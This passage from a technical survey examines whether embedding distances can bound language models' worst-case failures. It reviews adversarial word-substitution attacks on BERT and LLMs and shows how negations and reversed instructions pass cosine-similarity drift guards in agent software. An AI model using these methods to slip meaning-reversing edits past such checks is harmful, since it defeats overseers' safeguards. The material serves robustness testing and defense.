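The cloud determines the text even though its points have no explicit order. In a causal transformer, which reads from left to right, $h_l(x)$ depends only on the first $l$ tokens. Suppose that different token sequences always have different final hidden states (other researchers have proved that this holds almost surely). Each point in a cloud then identifies one prefix of the text. If $x$ and $y$ have the same cloud, they have the same number of tokens, and the final hidden state of $x$ is also the final hidden state of some prefix of $y$. So $x$ equals that prefix, and because $x$ and $y$ have the same length, the prefix is all of $y$.

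Different texts then never have distance zero, although they can be very close. Kornhardt and colleagues see it as an advantage that "cat on a mat" and "mat under a cat" stay close, but the same closeness is a drawback for the two currency requests.

A corpus is a distribution over texts, and each text is now a distribution over points. Comparing two corpora is therefore transport over transport: the cost of moving one text to another is itself the solution of a transport problem. With 5,000 texts on each side, there are 25 million such problems to solve before the outer one can begin. SOL avoids them by slicing twice:

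1. Pick a random direction and project every hidden state onto it. Each text becomes a list of numbers.
2. Sort each list. In one dimension, the cheapest plan matches the smallest number with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on, so no search is necessary.
3. Multiply each sorted list by a random smooth set of weights and average the result. Each text is now one number. For example, the sorted values 1, 2 and 3 with weights −1, 0 and 1 give 2/3, which reflects how spread out the values are.
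4. Sort the numbers for each corpus, match them in order, and average the squared differences.

SOL repeats this for every pair of 1,024 directions and 1,024 sets of weights, averages the results, multiplies by the dimension of the hidden states and takes the square root. If all the weights were constant, step 3 would give the average of the projected values, so two clouds with the same centre but different shapes would look identical.

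Slicing 5,000 texts per corpus took about a second on one graphics card, while computing the hidden states took 71 seconds with GPT-2 Large and 376 seconds with the larger model Dream. Slicing also makes it easier to estimate distances from samples in hundreds of dimensions. Kornhardt and colleagues prove a bound on SOL's sampling error that shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, so going from a thousand texts to a million cuts the bound by a factor of 5.6.

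### What moves the distance

Kornhardt and colleagues imitated mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same output, by taking two separate sets of 3,000 web texts and replacing more and more of one set with copies of a single text. Token entropy, the usual measure of variety, stayed at about 5.437 because it is computed on each text separately. Generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the texts are to a reference model, improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while SOL rose sharply.

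A second experiment started with news items that were half world news and half sport, then changed the mix of topics. SOL rose steadily both as sport items were removed and as business and technology items were added. A tester checking whether this month's prompts differ from last month's needs a distance that behaves this way.

The effect of rewriting individual texts matters more for a transport cost. Kornhardt and colleagues altered 5,000 documents in several ways and divided the resulting distance by the distance between two unaltered sets. Shuffling selected words gave a ratio of 15.75, swapping neighbouring words 9.63, reordering clauses 3.36 and reordering sentences 2.60. This order is plausible, since rearranging a text's sentences usually damages it less than scrambling its words.

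Encoders differ greatly in how they respond to small changes. Shuffling 1% of the words raised the squared distance by 46% with GPT-2 Large, but by only 2% to 6% with three encoders trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Kornhardt and colleagues regard the weak response as a fault, because SOL should detect any difference between corpora. For a transport cost, however, the tester wants a small response if the request is still clear after the shuffling.

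Position matters even more. In another test, they shuffled a fifth of the tokens within either the first or the last 5% of each text. The table gives the increase in SOL over its value for unaltered texts.

| Encoder | Direction of reading | Shuffled at the start | Shuffled at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | left to right | 52% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 1B | left to right | 135% | 5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | left to right | 112% | 4% |
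| Dream 7B | both directions | 80% | 85% |

In the left-to-right models, an early change counts for more than a late one because it alters every later hidden state. Using only the final hidden state reverses the bias, and changes at the end then count about nine to fifteen times as much as changes at the start. Feeding the text in twice and keeping only the second copy's vectors did not remove the imbalance either. With OLMo-2, corrupting the end then had about twice the effect of corrupting the start. Dream avoids most of the imbalance because each of its vectors depends on the whole text, which is one of the main reasons Kornhardt and colleagues recommend it.

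### Rescaling the vectors

Token vectors usually vary much more along some coordinates than others, so the straight-line distance between two vectors depends mostly on the high-variance coordinates, even if those have little to do with meaning.

Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models*, correct for this in a method called Top-W. Top-W decides which tokens a model may choose from at each step, partly by how far the probability of the excluded tokens would have to travel to reach the permitted ones. It scales every token's embedding $e_i$ to length one and then uses the distance

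$$d(i,j)=\sqrt{\sum_{\ell}\frac{(e_{i\ell}-e_{j\ell})^2}{\Phi_\ell+\varepsilon}},$$

where $\Phi_\ell$ is the variance of coordinate $\ell$ across the vocabulary and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This step is called diagonal whitening.

Whitening can change which of two tokens is closer to a third. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 and another 0.05. Token B differs from token A by 0.5 in the first coordinate only, and token C differs from A by 0.15 in the second only. Before whitening, C is closer to A. After whitening, B is closer, at a distance of about 1 compared with about 3 for C. Whitening the vectors may therefore change which failure is nearest to a given prompt, and so change the worst-case rate.

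It is hard to tell from the results how much whitening contributes. On school mathematics problems at the most random setting tested, Llama-3.1-8B got 73.09% right with Top-W and 39.35% with Top-H, a rule that ignores distances between tokens. But Top-W also separately rewards keeping more probability, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance, let alone the whitening. Diagonal whitening is also risky because it gives a coordinate that carries only noise as much influence as any other.

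### When token vectors move slightly

Ding, Hu and Fan (2026), in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, prove a simple limit on how far a text can move when its vectors change. Put the $m$ token vectors of a text in the rows $z_1,\dots,z_m$ of a matrix $Z$, and the altered vectors in $Z'$. Then

$$W_2\big(\mu(Z),\mu(Z')\big)\le\frac{\|Z-Z'\|_F}{\sqrt m}=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\|z_t-z'_t\|^2}.$$

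Here $\mu(Z)$ is the distribution that puts equal weight on each row of $Z$, and $W_2$ is the square root of the least average squared distance over all transport plans. The bound holds because sending every token to its own altered version is a permitted plan, so the minimum cannot be larger than that plan's average. If one vector out of 100 moves by 2, $W_2$ is at most 0.2, and if all of them move by 2, it is at most 2.

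Ding and colleagues use these distances to detect false answers. They sample ten answers to the same question and compute the average distance between their clouds, on the theory that the answers will be scattered if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Their score ranks a false answer above a correct one with probability about 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the model, one to two points better than the best of five other methods. The lemma implies that if each cloud moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the average distance changes by at most $2\varepsilon$.

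The lemma gives an upper bound on the transport cost of a change, so it can show that a harmless change has a low cost but not that a change of meaning has a high one. It also requires both texts to have the same number of tokens, so it doesn't apply when a "not" is inserted.

### Single-word reversals

With fixed word vectors, replacing one word in a text of $n$ words moves $1/n$ of the probability, so a one-word reversal has a cost equal to the distance between the two words divided by $n$. "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" has six words, so changing "safe" to "dangerous" moves 1/6 of the probability. The paraphrase "Can I eat this mushroom without getting ill?" has eight words and shares only "this", "mushroom" and "eat" with the original, so 3/8 of the probability stays in place and 5/8 has to move. The reversal therefore has a lower cost than the paraphrase unless the distance between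 "safe" and "dangerous" is at least 3.75 times the average distance that this 5/8 moves.

The vectors for "safe" and "dangerous" are probably close together, because they are learned from neighbouring words and the two words fit into many of the same sentences. Swapping one for the other also moves less of the probability in a longer prompt, only 0.5% in a prompt of 200 words. Some methods delete common words from a fixed list before comparing texts, and if "not" is on that list, adding it to a sentence has zero transport cost.

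Using hidden states removes the transport costs of exactly zero, but some costs remain very low. In a left-to-right model, changing token $k$ of $n$ leaves the first $k-1$ vectors unchanged, so at most $(n-k+1)/n$ of the probability moves. If a 100-token prompt ends with its question, changing the last token to reverse the question's meaning moves at most 1% of the probability, while changing "Hi" to "Hello" at the beginning may move all of it. An encoder that reads in both directions removes this limit, but its construction doesn't guarantee that reversing the meaning has a higher transport cost than changing the greeting. The SOL experiments shuffle, insert and replace tokens at random, and none of them tests reversals of meaning separately.

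SOL compares two corpora without using a failure set, so it does not bound a failure rate by itself. A tester could still use it as the cost $c(x,y)$ between single texts and search for failing variants of each prompt, as with any other cost.

Using SOL to choose the radius is riskier. Ichiba and Shi's approach would set the radius to the distance between the tested prompts and a later collection. But SOL matches the texts afresh in every slice, so it never exceeds the full transport-over-transport distance and may fall well below it. A ball built with the full distance and a SOL radius may therefore leave out prompts that the tester wanted to include.

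## Similarity thresholds and reported attack success

Researchers who search for failures in text models usually limit how much each text may change, not the average change across texts. An attack program alters a text until the model gets it wrong, and a similarity check discards any version too far from the original. The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled texts for which the program finds a failing version that passes the check. The program can miss failures, so this rate is a lower bound on the share of those texts whose distance to failure is within the limit.

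Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measured how much the attack success rate depends on the similarity threshold. They tested classifiers of that time, mainly BERT (110 million parameters), so their numbers do not describe current language models.

### How human judges set the limits

The two attacks they examined, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, replace words with near neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms further apart. TextFooler accepts a replacement if the cosine similarity of the two word vectors (one minus their cosine distance) is at least 0.5 and a sentence encoder's vectors for the altered and original texts are close enough. GeneticAttack requires a word similarity of at least 0.75 and searches by generating new versions from the most promising earlier ones.

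Many of the altered texts no longer mean the same thing as the originals. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. The new label is arguably right, but it still counts as a classifier failure.

Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4, which means "agree", so they used more human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler:

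1. For words, workers rated whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. From the average ratings at each level of similarity, Morris and colleagues chose a minimum of 0.9.
2. For sentences, they kept the word limit at 0.9 and ran the attack with minimum similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. They took 100 altered texts at each level and collected ten ratings per text, 5,000 in all. They chose 0.98, where workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same.

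The workers often disagreed, and at 0.98 an average of only 5.6 of the ten chose the most popular answer. Some individual texts could still have changed in meaning when the average rating was 4. The wording of the question also matters, because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share many words, even if the meanings differ.

The table gives attack success on BERT. The last two columns give the results when Morris and colleagues removed one of the stricter limits and kept the other.

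| Dataset | Original limits | Stricter limits | Without the sentence limit | Without the word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

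Attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points on the same classifiers. The stricter attack also included a grammar checker, but removing it raised success by less than two percentage points. On the three datasets that people rated, the average rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18.

The limits affected success rates far more than the search method did. In a separate run on the film-review sentences, Morris and colleagues tested both search methods under the same limits. Under the original TextFooler limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's on 91.1%. Under the stricter limits, the rates fell to 12.0% and 10.6%. This comparison shows that TextFooler's higher published success rate came from its looser limits.

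### Limits per text and average budgets

A limit of $s$ per text is equivalent to a transport cost of zero for changes up to $s$ and infinity for larger ones. The worst-case failure rate is then $F(s)$, the share of texts within distance $s$ of a failure. Lowering $s$ cannot raise this rate because it allows no new changes. A Wasserstein radius limits only the average transport cost across texts, so a single text can move much farther.

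With 100 prompts and a radius of 0.02 in cosine distance, the distances moved can total at most 2. One plan moves every prompt by 0.02, to a similarity of 0.98. Another moves two prompts by 1, the distance between vectors at right angles, and leaves the other 98 unchanged. Both plans move the prompts by 0.02 on average, so the ball contains both results, but the second plan has probably replaced two prompts with unrelated text. If a model fails only on texts at distance 1 from each prompt, its worst-case failure rate is 0% when the limit of 0.02 applies to each text and 2% when it applies to the average.

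A success rate under a per-text limit still says something about the Wasserstein worst case. Write $V(r)$ for the worst-case rate at radius $r$. Moving the share $F(s)$ to failure costs at most $s$ per text, or $sF(s)$ on average, so a radius of $sF(s)$ is enough to reach a rate of $F(s)$. That same budget can move at most a further share $F(s)$ of the probability by more than $s$, because each unit moved that far costs more than $s$. Therefore

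$$F(s)\;\le\;V\big(sF(s)\big)\;\le\;2F(s).$$

The stricter attack succeeded on 10.6% of the film-review sentences within a sentence distance of 0.02. A radius of 0.02 × 0.106, or about 0.0021, is therefore enough to reach a failure rate of 10.6% among the sentences that the classifier gets right. A tester might instead set the radius to 0.02 because people accepted a similarity of 0.98. That radius is about nine times as large, which leaves room for the worst-case distribution to include changes that nobody accepted.

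The human ratings also depend on the word limit, because the workers saw only texts that had already passed the word limit when the sentence limit was set. A transport cost based only on sentence embeddings has no word limit, so the last column of the table is the relevant one. In that column, the attack succeeded on 52.9% of the film-review sentences while sentence similarity stayed at 0.98 or above, but the ratings do not show how many of those texts kept their meaning.

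A tester can combine the two kinds of limit by using cosine distance as the cost and making it infinite for any change outside the limits that people accepted. The worst-case rate then never exceeds $F(s)$ at any radius.

### Correcting success rates by human judgement

Stricter limits remove many harmless changes along with the harmful ones. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) estimated how many reported successes are genuine. For each attack and dataset, five annotators scored up to 100 successful alterations from 1 to 4 on whether they kept the original meaning. An alteration counted as valid if its average score was at least 2.5. The "real" attack success rate is the reported rate multiplied by the valid share.

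The table shows their results for attacks on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, with the Universal Sentence Encoder checking sentence similarity. The last column is for the stricter version of TextFooler from Morris and colleagues.

| Dataset | TextFooler, reported | TextFooler, corrected | Stricter version, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 96.4% | 41.5% | 0.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
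| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 2.6% |

On the film-review sentences, 43 of the 100 checked alterations were valid. The loose limits therefore more than doubled the failure rate, while the strict ones excluded almost all of the failures that people accepted as genuine. A transport cost can make either error, and both occurred here on the same classifier and texts.

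The corrected rate may be too high, because 2.5 is only the midpoint of the scale and the annotators judged whether the texts had "similar meaning", which is close to the wording that Morris and colleagues warn about. It may also be too low, because people check only the one failing version the attack returned for each text, and another version might have failed while keeping the meaning.

Herel and colleagues' results suggest such missed versions are common. When they replaced the sentence encoder with one built from classifiers trained on labelled data, TextFooler's corrected rate on the film-review sentences rose from 41.5% to 61.4%. This is partly because the Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, a weakness the next section explains.

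Morris and colleagues report that the stricter attack succeeded on 10.6% of film-review sentences, while Herel and colleagues report 0.3%. The two studies used different classifiers and sentence encoders. A similarity limit that people have calibrated for one encoder may be much too strict or too loose for another.

### Do the limits matter for language models?

In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked the language models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct by replacing up to five words per text with neighbours from the same kind of word vectors. They kept a swap if it lowered the confidence the model expressed in its answer.

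Two recent studies report attack success at more than one similarity threshold. One of them, *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), tests attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of texts such as spam and hate speech. A language model scored each altered text's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. Raising the minimum score from 5 to 7 changed the success rate by 8 percentage points or less in six of eight cases. In the other two, the rate fell from 62.9% to 40.6% for Llama on spam messages and from 70.9% to 59.5% for GPT-4o on false news.

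Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, compared six cosine similarity limits. The language model had to answer a question using a supplied document, and the attack changed words in the question to push the model towards replying "Unable to answer". During the search, the attack used a sentence encoder to discard altered questions below the limit. Afterwards, a second language model judged whether the original and altered questions were equivalent. The table shows the success rates before and after this check for two models with about a billion parameters each.

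| Minimum cosine similarity | Gemma 3 1B, before check | Gemma 3 1B, after check | Llama 3.2 1B, before check | Llama 3.2 1B, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 15.4% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 14.3% | 100% | 8.3% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 7.1% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 92.3% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

The effect persists on small language models, but here it comes almost entirely from the check on meaning. The cosine limit alone made little difference, since the attack still succeeded on at least 80% of questions at a limit of 0.99. This fits the results on BERT without the word-vector limit, because this attack has no such limit either. It takes replacements from BERT's predictions of which words fit the context, and these can include antonyms.

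Each figure in the table is based on about 12 to 15 questions, so the after-check columns differ by one to three questions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that 0.99 is the best limit because it gives the highest success after the check, but the sample is too small to establish that. A looser limit only adds permitted changes, so the true share of questions with a harmless failing version cannot be smaller at 0.75 than at 0.99. If the measured share is smaller at 0.75, the search must have missed some of those versions. For larger models, Sharma and colleagues report success only after the check, so how much the check lowers it is unknown.

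The before-check figures are the relevant ones for a transport cost based on the same encoder. At a similarity of 0.99, the altered questions are within a cosine distance of 0.01 of the originals. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.008 therefore gives Gemma a worst-case failure rate of at least 80% on questions it originally answered correctly. The second model judged that the alteration had changed the question's meaning in three quarters of those failures.

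## Sentence embeddings, negations and paraphrases

Sentence encoders, like word vectors, learn meaning largely from neighbouring words, which is why the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the "so good" and "so bad" film sentences a similarity of 0.90. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) attribute insensitivity to "not" to the same cause in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. In one of their examples, the encoder MPNet gives "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

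With cosine distance, the transport cost is 0.19 for denying the claim and 0.22 for emphatically agreeing with it. Two studies from 2026 measured how often a denial wrongly gets a lower cost than an agreement.

### Similarity checks in agent software

Software built around language models often has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. An agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, may reword its own instructions. Some agents include a drift guard, which compares the new wording with the original and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Other components check whether an old answer can be reused for a new question, or whether one document repeats another. A common method is to compare the cosine similarity of the texts' sentence embeddings with a fixed threshold.

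Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a drift guard in production use that raises an alarm when the similarity drops below 0.60. The guard flagged none of the 56 rewritten instructions with a changed meaning and none of the 15 faithful ones. One rewrite turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, with a similarity of 0.9608.

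A higher threshold would not have helped. The altered instructions had similarities between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993, so the two ranges overlap almost completely. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy reached only 0.573 on one set of texts and 0.550 on the other. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful texts and the accuracy on altered ones, so a check that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.)

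Frias found that sentence embeddings handled changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" turned into "should", even worse than negations. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite is more similar to its original than a randomly chosen altered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means that the altered rewrite is always more similar. On the two sets of texts, negations scored 0.433 and 0.442, changed quantities 0.160 and 0.067, and weakened obligations 0.000 and 0.125. In a small ball around medical instructions, the worst case would therefore tend to use altered doses before faithful rewrites.

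### Word overlap as a confounder

Reversing an instruction usually changes one or two words, while fully restating it changes nearly all of them. Frias measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" share three of five words, so their index is 0.6. In Frias's texts, natural reversals had an index of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06.

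A test that compares natural reversals with natural restatements therefore varies two things at once, the meaning and the wording. To separate them, Frias built a set of texts with all four combinations. These examples are invented, for the original "Withhold the study drug from patients with chest pain":

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the trial drug from patients with chest pain. | Anyone whose chest hurts must not receive the medication. |
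| Opposite decision | Give the study drug to patients with chest pain. | Anyone whose chest hurts should still receive the medication. |

The set has 80 pairs, from two tasks with ten originals each and four variants per original. One task is judging whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other is judging whether a rewritten instruction keeps a constraint. Frias matched the overlap without running any encoder, so the choice of texts could not favour a particular encoder. The audit then covered seven encoders, two of them in two settings, for nine configurations in total.

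The naive comparison uses only two of the four cells, opposite decisions with high overlap and same decisions with low overlap. Its AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the other five. In all 180 combinations of the nine configurations and 20 originals, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did, by factors of 2.6 to 10.3. These results make every encoder appear to rank meaning backwards, which Frias at first took for a main finding.

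When the reversal and the paraphrase had the same overlap, however, the reversal moved the embedding farther in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. Two encoders, bge and mxbai, did best, scoring 0.90 and 0.895 on the hypotheses and 0.79 and 0.82 on the constraints when both the reversal and the paraphrase had an overlap of about 0.72. The configuration inside the drift guard scored 0.535 and 0.440 on the two tasks, about chance. Some encoders' embeddings therefore reflect a reversal, but a change in wording usually has a larger effect. All nine configurations separated high from low overlap almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975.

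Although the naive comparison is misleading about what the encoders represent, it is the relevant one for a transport cost, because a tester cannot hold word overlap fixed inside a Wasserstein ball. With Frias's factors, a budget large enough to restate one prompt in new words could reverse the meaning of at least two or three others.

Word overlap also explains why no single threshold works. Frias found that the best cosine similarity thresholds for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by a median of 0.264, and the kind of pair is unknown when a check is in use. At five thresholds used in real software, from 0.30 to 0.95, the nine configurations had a median balanced accuracy of 0.525 on the two tasks and never exceeded 0.700. A LangChain filter that drops documents as redundant at a similarity of 0.95 dropped the document that disagreed in 20% to 90% of cases, depending on the encoder.

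### Three repairs that failed

Frias tried the repairs an engineer would probably try first, and tested them on two sets of instructions. A separate session wrote the second set without access to the first set or the code.

The first repair replaced the encoder with mxbai and scored 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second, where 0.5 is chance. The second repair based the decision on word overlap as well as similarity and scored 0.750 and 0.533. The third repair used a cross-encoder, a model that reads both texts together and judges whether one follows from the other, and scored 0.831 and 0.533.

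Correcting for word overlap failed because the relation between wording and meaning differs between sets of texts. Word overlap for faithful rewrites ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. A tester who adjusts cosine distance for overlap on one collection of prompts can expect the correction to fail on another.

All of these numbers rest on little data. Each cell of the design has ten pairs, and most of the confidence intervals for single cells include chance. The interval for bge's 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. One language model generated the pairs, one annotator labelled them, and they are all short instructions or hypotheses in a similar style. The language-model agents that reviewed Frias's main claims do not replace a second human annotator. The 0 out of 56 result comes from a single deployed system.

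### The same pattern in larger tests

Two studies from 2025 support the same conclusion with many more sentences. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences built around each of 1,200 words and then alter them. The table gives the average angle, in degrees, between the embeddings of a sentence and its altered version. A larger angle means a larger cosine distance.

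| Encoder | One word replaced by a synonym | One word replaced by an antonym | Negation added | Whole sentence paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18.1 | 27.2 | 38.5 | 42.6 |
| SimCSE | 9.4 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 3 | 12.4 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| LLaMA 2 | 12.9 | 16.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Mistral | 11.2 | 14.9 | 19.7 | 25.9 |
| OLMo | 13.8 | 18.7 | 24.5 | 31.2 |
| OpenELM | 8.6 | 9.9 | 13.0 | 20.1 |

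The first two columns are close to a matched comparison, since each version differs from the original by one word. All seven encoders put these two columns in the right order, though OpenELM only just does. The last two columns are not matched, and six of the seven encoders move the embedding farther for a paraphrase than for a negation. SimCSE moves it half a degree farther for the negation.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) takes pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and adds a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. In one pair, people rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine recent encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both.

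For pairs that people rated at least 0.8, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time, on average over eight encoders. That is much better than 0 out of 180, probably because these paraphrases keep more of the original words. The two polar bear sentences share five of their ten distinct words, while Frias's restatements share about 6%. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer 52% of the time.

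### The selective gap

An average can hide the one cheap reversal that a worst-case distribution would use. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, defines a stricter quantity for one text at a time. It starts from two finite lists of variants of a text $x$. The list $G_{\mathrm{inv}}(x)$ contains harmless changes, such as synonyms, a switch from active to passive, or a typing error. The list $G_{\mathrm{sig}}(x)$ contains meaning-changing edits, such as a negation, a different name or a different quantity. Let $E(x)$ be the embedding of $x$, scaled to length one. Then

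$$R_{\mathrm{inv}}^2=\max_{x'\in G_{\mathrm{inv}}(x)}\|E(x')-E(x)\|^2,\qquad R_{\mathrm{sig}}^2=\min_{x'\in G_{\mathrm{sig}}(x)}\|E(x')-E(x)\|^2,$$

and the selective gap is $\Delta^2=R_{\mathrm{sig}}^2-R_{\mathrm{inv}}^2$. (Despite the square in the symbol, it can be negative.) The gap is positive when even the nearest meaning-changing edit lies farther away than the farthest harmless change. Half of each squared distance is a cosine distance, so a positive gap means that some limit on cosine distance admits every listed harmless change and no listed meaning-changing edit. An encoder that gives every text the same vector has $R_{\mathrm{inv}}^2=0$, which sounds ideal, but its gap is zero as well.

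Koomullil also proves a bound on how much a harmless change can affect a search. Let $d$ be the embedding of a document, also of length one. For every listed harmless variant $x'$,

$$|\langle E(x),d\rangle-\langle E(x'),d\rangle|=|\langle E(x)-E(x'),d\rangle|\le\|E(x)-E(x')\|\,\|d\|\le R_{\mathrm{inv}}.$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If $R_{\mathrm{inv}}^2$ is 0.04, then no listed rewording can change the similarity to any document by more than 0.2. A document with a similarity of 0.75 therefore stays above a threshold of 0.5 under every listed rewording. The bound holds whatever the sign of the gap, but it covers only the rewordings on the list.

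It is also loose. Koomullil tested whether $R_{\mathrm{inv}}$ predicts when a paraphrase changes the ten documents a search returns. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.13 and 0.15.

Adding a variant to either list cannot increase the gap, because it cannot lower the maximum or raise the minimum. The gap for any finite lists is therefore an upper bound on the gap for all possible rewordings and reversals. If the labels are right, a negative gap will stay negative however many variants are added, but a positive gap may disappear.

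Even if reversing a prompt's meaning always moves its embedding farther than harmless rewording does, a Wasserstein ball can still include reversals, because the radius limits only the average distance. If harmless changes move a prompt by up to 0.10 in cosine distance and reversals move it by 0.15, a radius of 0.10 allows a plan that rewords every prompt, but also one that reverses two thirds of them. The tester would again need to limit the distance for each text as well.

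### Short questions and long passages

Koomullil measured the gap on 209 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. GPT-5 wrote 25 harmless variants and 15 meaning-changing edits of each question, and three other language models checked the labels. Each pair of these judges had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.887.

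The gap was positive for 29.7% of the questions with OpenAI's encoder text-embedding-3-large and for 19.6% with a version of MPNet. Koomullil had set targets of 80% and 60% in advance. The median gaps were −0.070 and −0.109, respectively.

The result depends strongly on which changes are on the lists. These are some of the shares for the OpenAI encoder:

| Harmless changes on the list | Meaning-changing edits on the list | Share of questions with a positive gap |
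|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals, punctuation | A different name | 96.7% |
| Synonyms | A different name | 91.3% |
| Spacing, capitals, punctuation | Negation | 86.5% |
| Full paraphrase | A different name | 84.7% |
| Synonyms | Negation | 83.6% |
| Full paraphrase | One changed attribute, such as a date | 45.0% |

Part of the improvement is automatic, since shorter lists always give a larger gap. Koomullil also chose this breakdown after seeing the overall result. The order of the rows still fits Frias's account. Cosine distance does well when the harmless changes keep most of the words, and it does worst when a full paraphrase is compared with a small factual edit.

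Koomullil then repeated the test on 64 passages with a median length of about 110 tokens. The gap was positive for all 64 with the OpenAI encoder (median 0.390) and for 63 with MPNet (median 0.419), and the results were the same or nearly the same for every combination of edit types. With 64 passages, the 95% confidence intervals for the share with a positive gap extend down to 94% for the OpenAI encoder and 92% for MPNet.

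Despite this, other evidence makes it doubtful that cosine distance is a good transport cost for long prompts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the encoder SONAR. A 44-word sentence from US federal regulations states that "additional funding may be available" for certain grants. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gives a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while changing it to "may not be" gives 0.98. The cosine distance is therefore 0.02 for the negation and 0.04 for the affirmative variant. With only these two variants on the lists, the selective gap is already −0.04, and more variants could only lower it.

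This example uses one sentence and one encoder, and a strict judge might say that "very well" changes the meaning a little. It also adds two words, while "not" adds only one. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, avoid this difference in length by inserting exactly one word each time, either an article or a "not", at random places in Dutch and English sentences. They measured how much the similarity distributions for the two kinds of insertion overlap, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical).

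In sentences from web pages, the overlap for the multilingual encoder LaBSE was 0.36 for short English sentences and 0.56 for English sentences of all lengths. In Dutch, the values were 0.46 and 0.52. The overlap was higher for sentences of all lengths than for short ones in 12 of 14 comparisons, which covered seven ways of computing a vector, each in both languages. Randomly inserting "not" often produces ungrammatical sentences, so the test measures sensitivity to the word itself more than sensitivity to natural negations.

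*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tests encoders on both single sentences and paragraphs. For each English text and its translation, the researchers made an altered English version in which one sentence had a negation, an antonym, a more general word or swapped roles ("who did what to whom"). An encoder passes if it places the translation closer to the original than to the altered version. Word overlap has little effect on the result, because both English versions are compared with the same foreign text. Averaged over encoders and languages, accuracy was 15.4% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences in one collection and 16.0% lower in another. Negation was the easiest of the four edits to detect.

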